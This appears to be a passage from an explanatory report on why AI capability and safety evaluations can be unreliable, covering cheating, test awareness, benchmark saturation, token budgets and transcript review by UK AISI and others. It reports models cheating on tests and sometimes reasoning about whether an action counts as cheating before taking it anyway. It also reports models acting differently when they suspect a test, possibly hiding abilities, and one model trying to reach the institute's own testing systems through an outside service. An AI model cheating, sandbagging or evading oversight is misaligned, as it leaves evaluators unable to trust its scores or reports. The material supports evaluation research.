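Asking the models whether they cheated is an unreliable check. Their answers described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes described it as allowed. Their written reasoning is also unreliable. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of its cases. In some cases, a model's reasoning addressed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway.

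### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The AI Security Institute found a few such cases when it checked more than 2,700 transcripts for the Trends Report.

If a model hides an ability during a capability test, its score will be too low. In a test of its tendencies, a model that behaves well because it suspects someone is watching will look safer than it is. UK AISI raised this possibility about its sabotage tests and its simulation with GPT-6 Astra.

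A model that believes it is in a simulation can also look more dangerous, because it thinks nobody can get hurt and might do things it would not do to real people. In August 2026, AISI could not say how far the agent in the July incident believed it was in a fictional scenario, though the institute's later experiments made it seem less likely that the agent was honestly mistaken.

Testers can count how often a model mentions being tested, as UK AISI did in November 2025, but the count does not show how much the model changed its behaviour. This bias is therefore harder to estimate than the effect of a low token limit, which testers can measure by rerunning the task with more tokens.

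### When the best models complete the test

A test suite is saturated when the best models solve almost all its tasks. The results are then good evidence that a model has the abilities the suite covers, but they don't measure how much further those abilities go. Saturation therefore makes the strongest models look less capable than they are and hides the differences between them.

By May 2026, models did so well on UK AISI's suite of short cyber tasks that the institute limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, AISI wrote, success rates were too high for it to calculate time horizons. The limit also made it easier to compare new models with old ones.

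Even a perfect score leaves some doubt when the test is small. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours. A model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would still solve six chosen at random about 5% of the time, since

0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05.

The six successes show that the model can do some very long tasks, but they are weaker evidence that it can do nearly all of them.

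### What the assessors are doing about it

Reading transcripts can correct scores that overstate or understate a model's ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faults in tool use, both of which can lower a score even when the model has the ability being tested. Specialists from other US agencies also read transcripts for the 2024 test of o1 and told US AISI and UK AISI how realistic they thought the tasks were. AISI has since published tools to help other testers review transcripts, most recently Transect in October 2026.

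Transcripts are often too long for people to read in full, so testers need automated monitors, which make mistakes. Reviews also take time, and AISI warns that testers may not have enough if companies release models faster. It cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was significantly affected by cheating. AISI also expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve.

Hamin and Edelman also recommend preventing cheating by closing loopholes and stating the rules clearly in the instructions. They want testers to agree on which tools and information a model may use in each benchmark, to make results easier to compare. Clear rules make it easier to decide what counts as cheating, but a model may still break them, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in UK AISI's simulation.

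The obvious response to saturation is to set harder tasks. In May 2026, AISI said it was building new cyber ranges and planned to add active defences. But a new test can quickly prove too easy, as Zero Energy did for two OpenAI models the first time AISI used it.

Harder tasks can also encourage the behaviour that makes results unreliable. AISI sees good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. In one cyber test that a set-up mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. Testers therefore have to make sure that very hard tasks can be solved within the rules, which takes more work as tasks get harder.

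AISI now tests frontier models with several token budgets and reports how their performance changes. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve harder tasks. A failure at that budget would be better evidence that the model lacks the ability, at least with the software and tools used in the test.

A single attempt with a larger token budget is affordable. At 50 million tokens, the institute's cyber runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many criminals could also afford. But each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last. If the model in the institute's illustration kept gaining 5.4 points per doubling, raising its success rate from 30% to 50% would take about 650 million tokens per attempt, 13 times as many as it needed to reach 30%. Testers also need many attempts at many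 tasks. They are working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but don't yet know how well this will work. With larger budgets, models also approach the maximum score on existing tests sooner.

Governments are trying to agree on evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national institutes. According to AISI's summaries, the network published points of consensus and open questions about AI evaluations in February 2026, then met in Seoul that summer to continue outlining best practice. In a separate international exercise in July 2025, participants worked on methods for testing agents, covering fraud, cyber attacks and leaks of sensitive information.

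Shared methods would make it easier to tell whether two institutes' results differ because of the models or because of the tests. They would not remove flaws common to all the institutes, such as the difficulty of telling whether a model has detected that it is being tested. The network also can't give its members access to models. In September 2025, according to eWeek, Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. A year later, the company released Mythos 5.1 without first giving UK AISI access.
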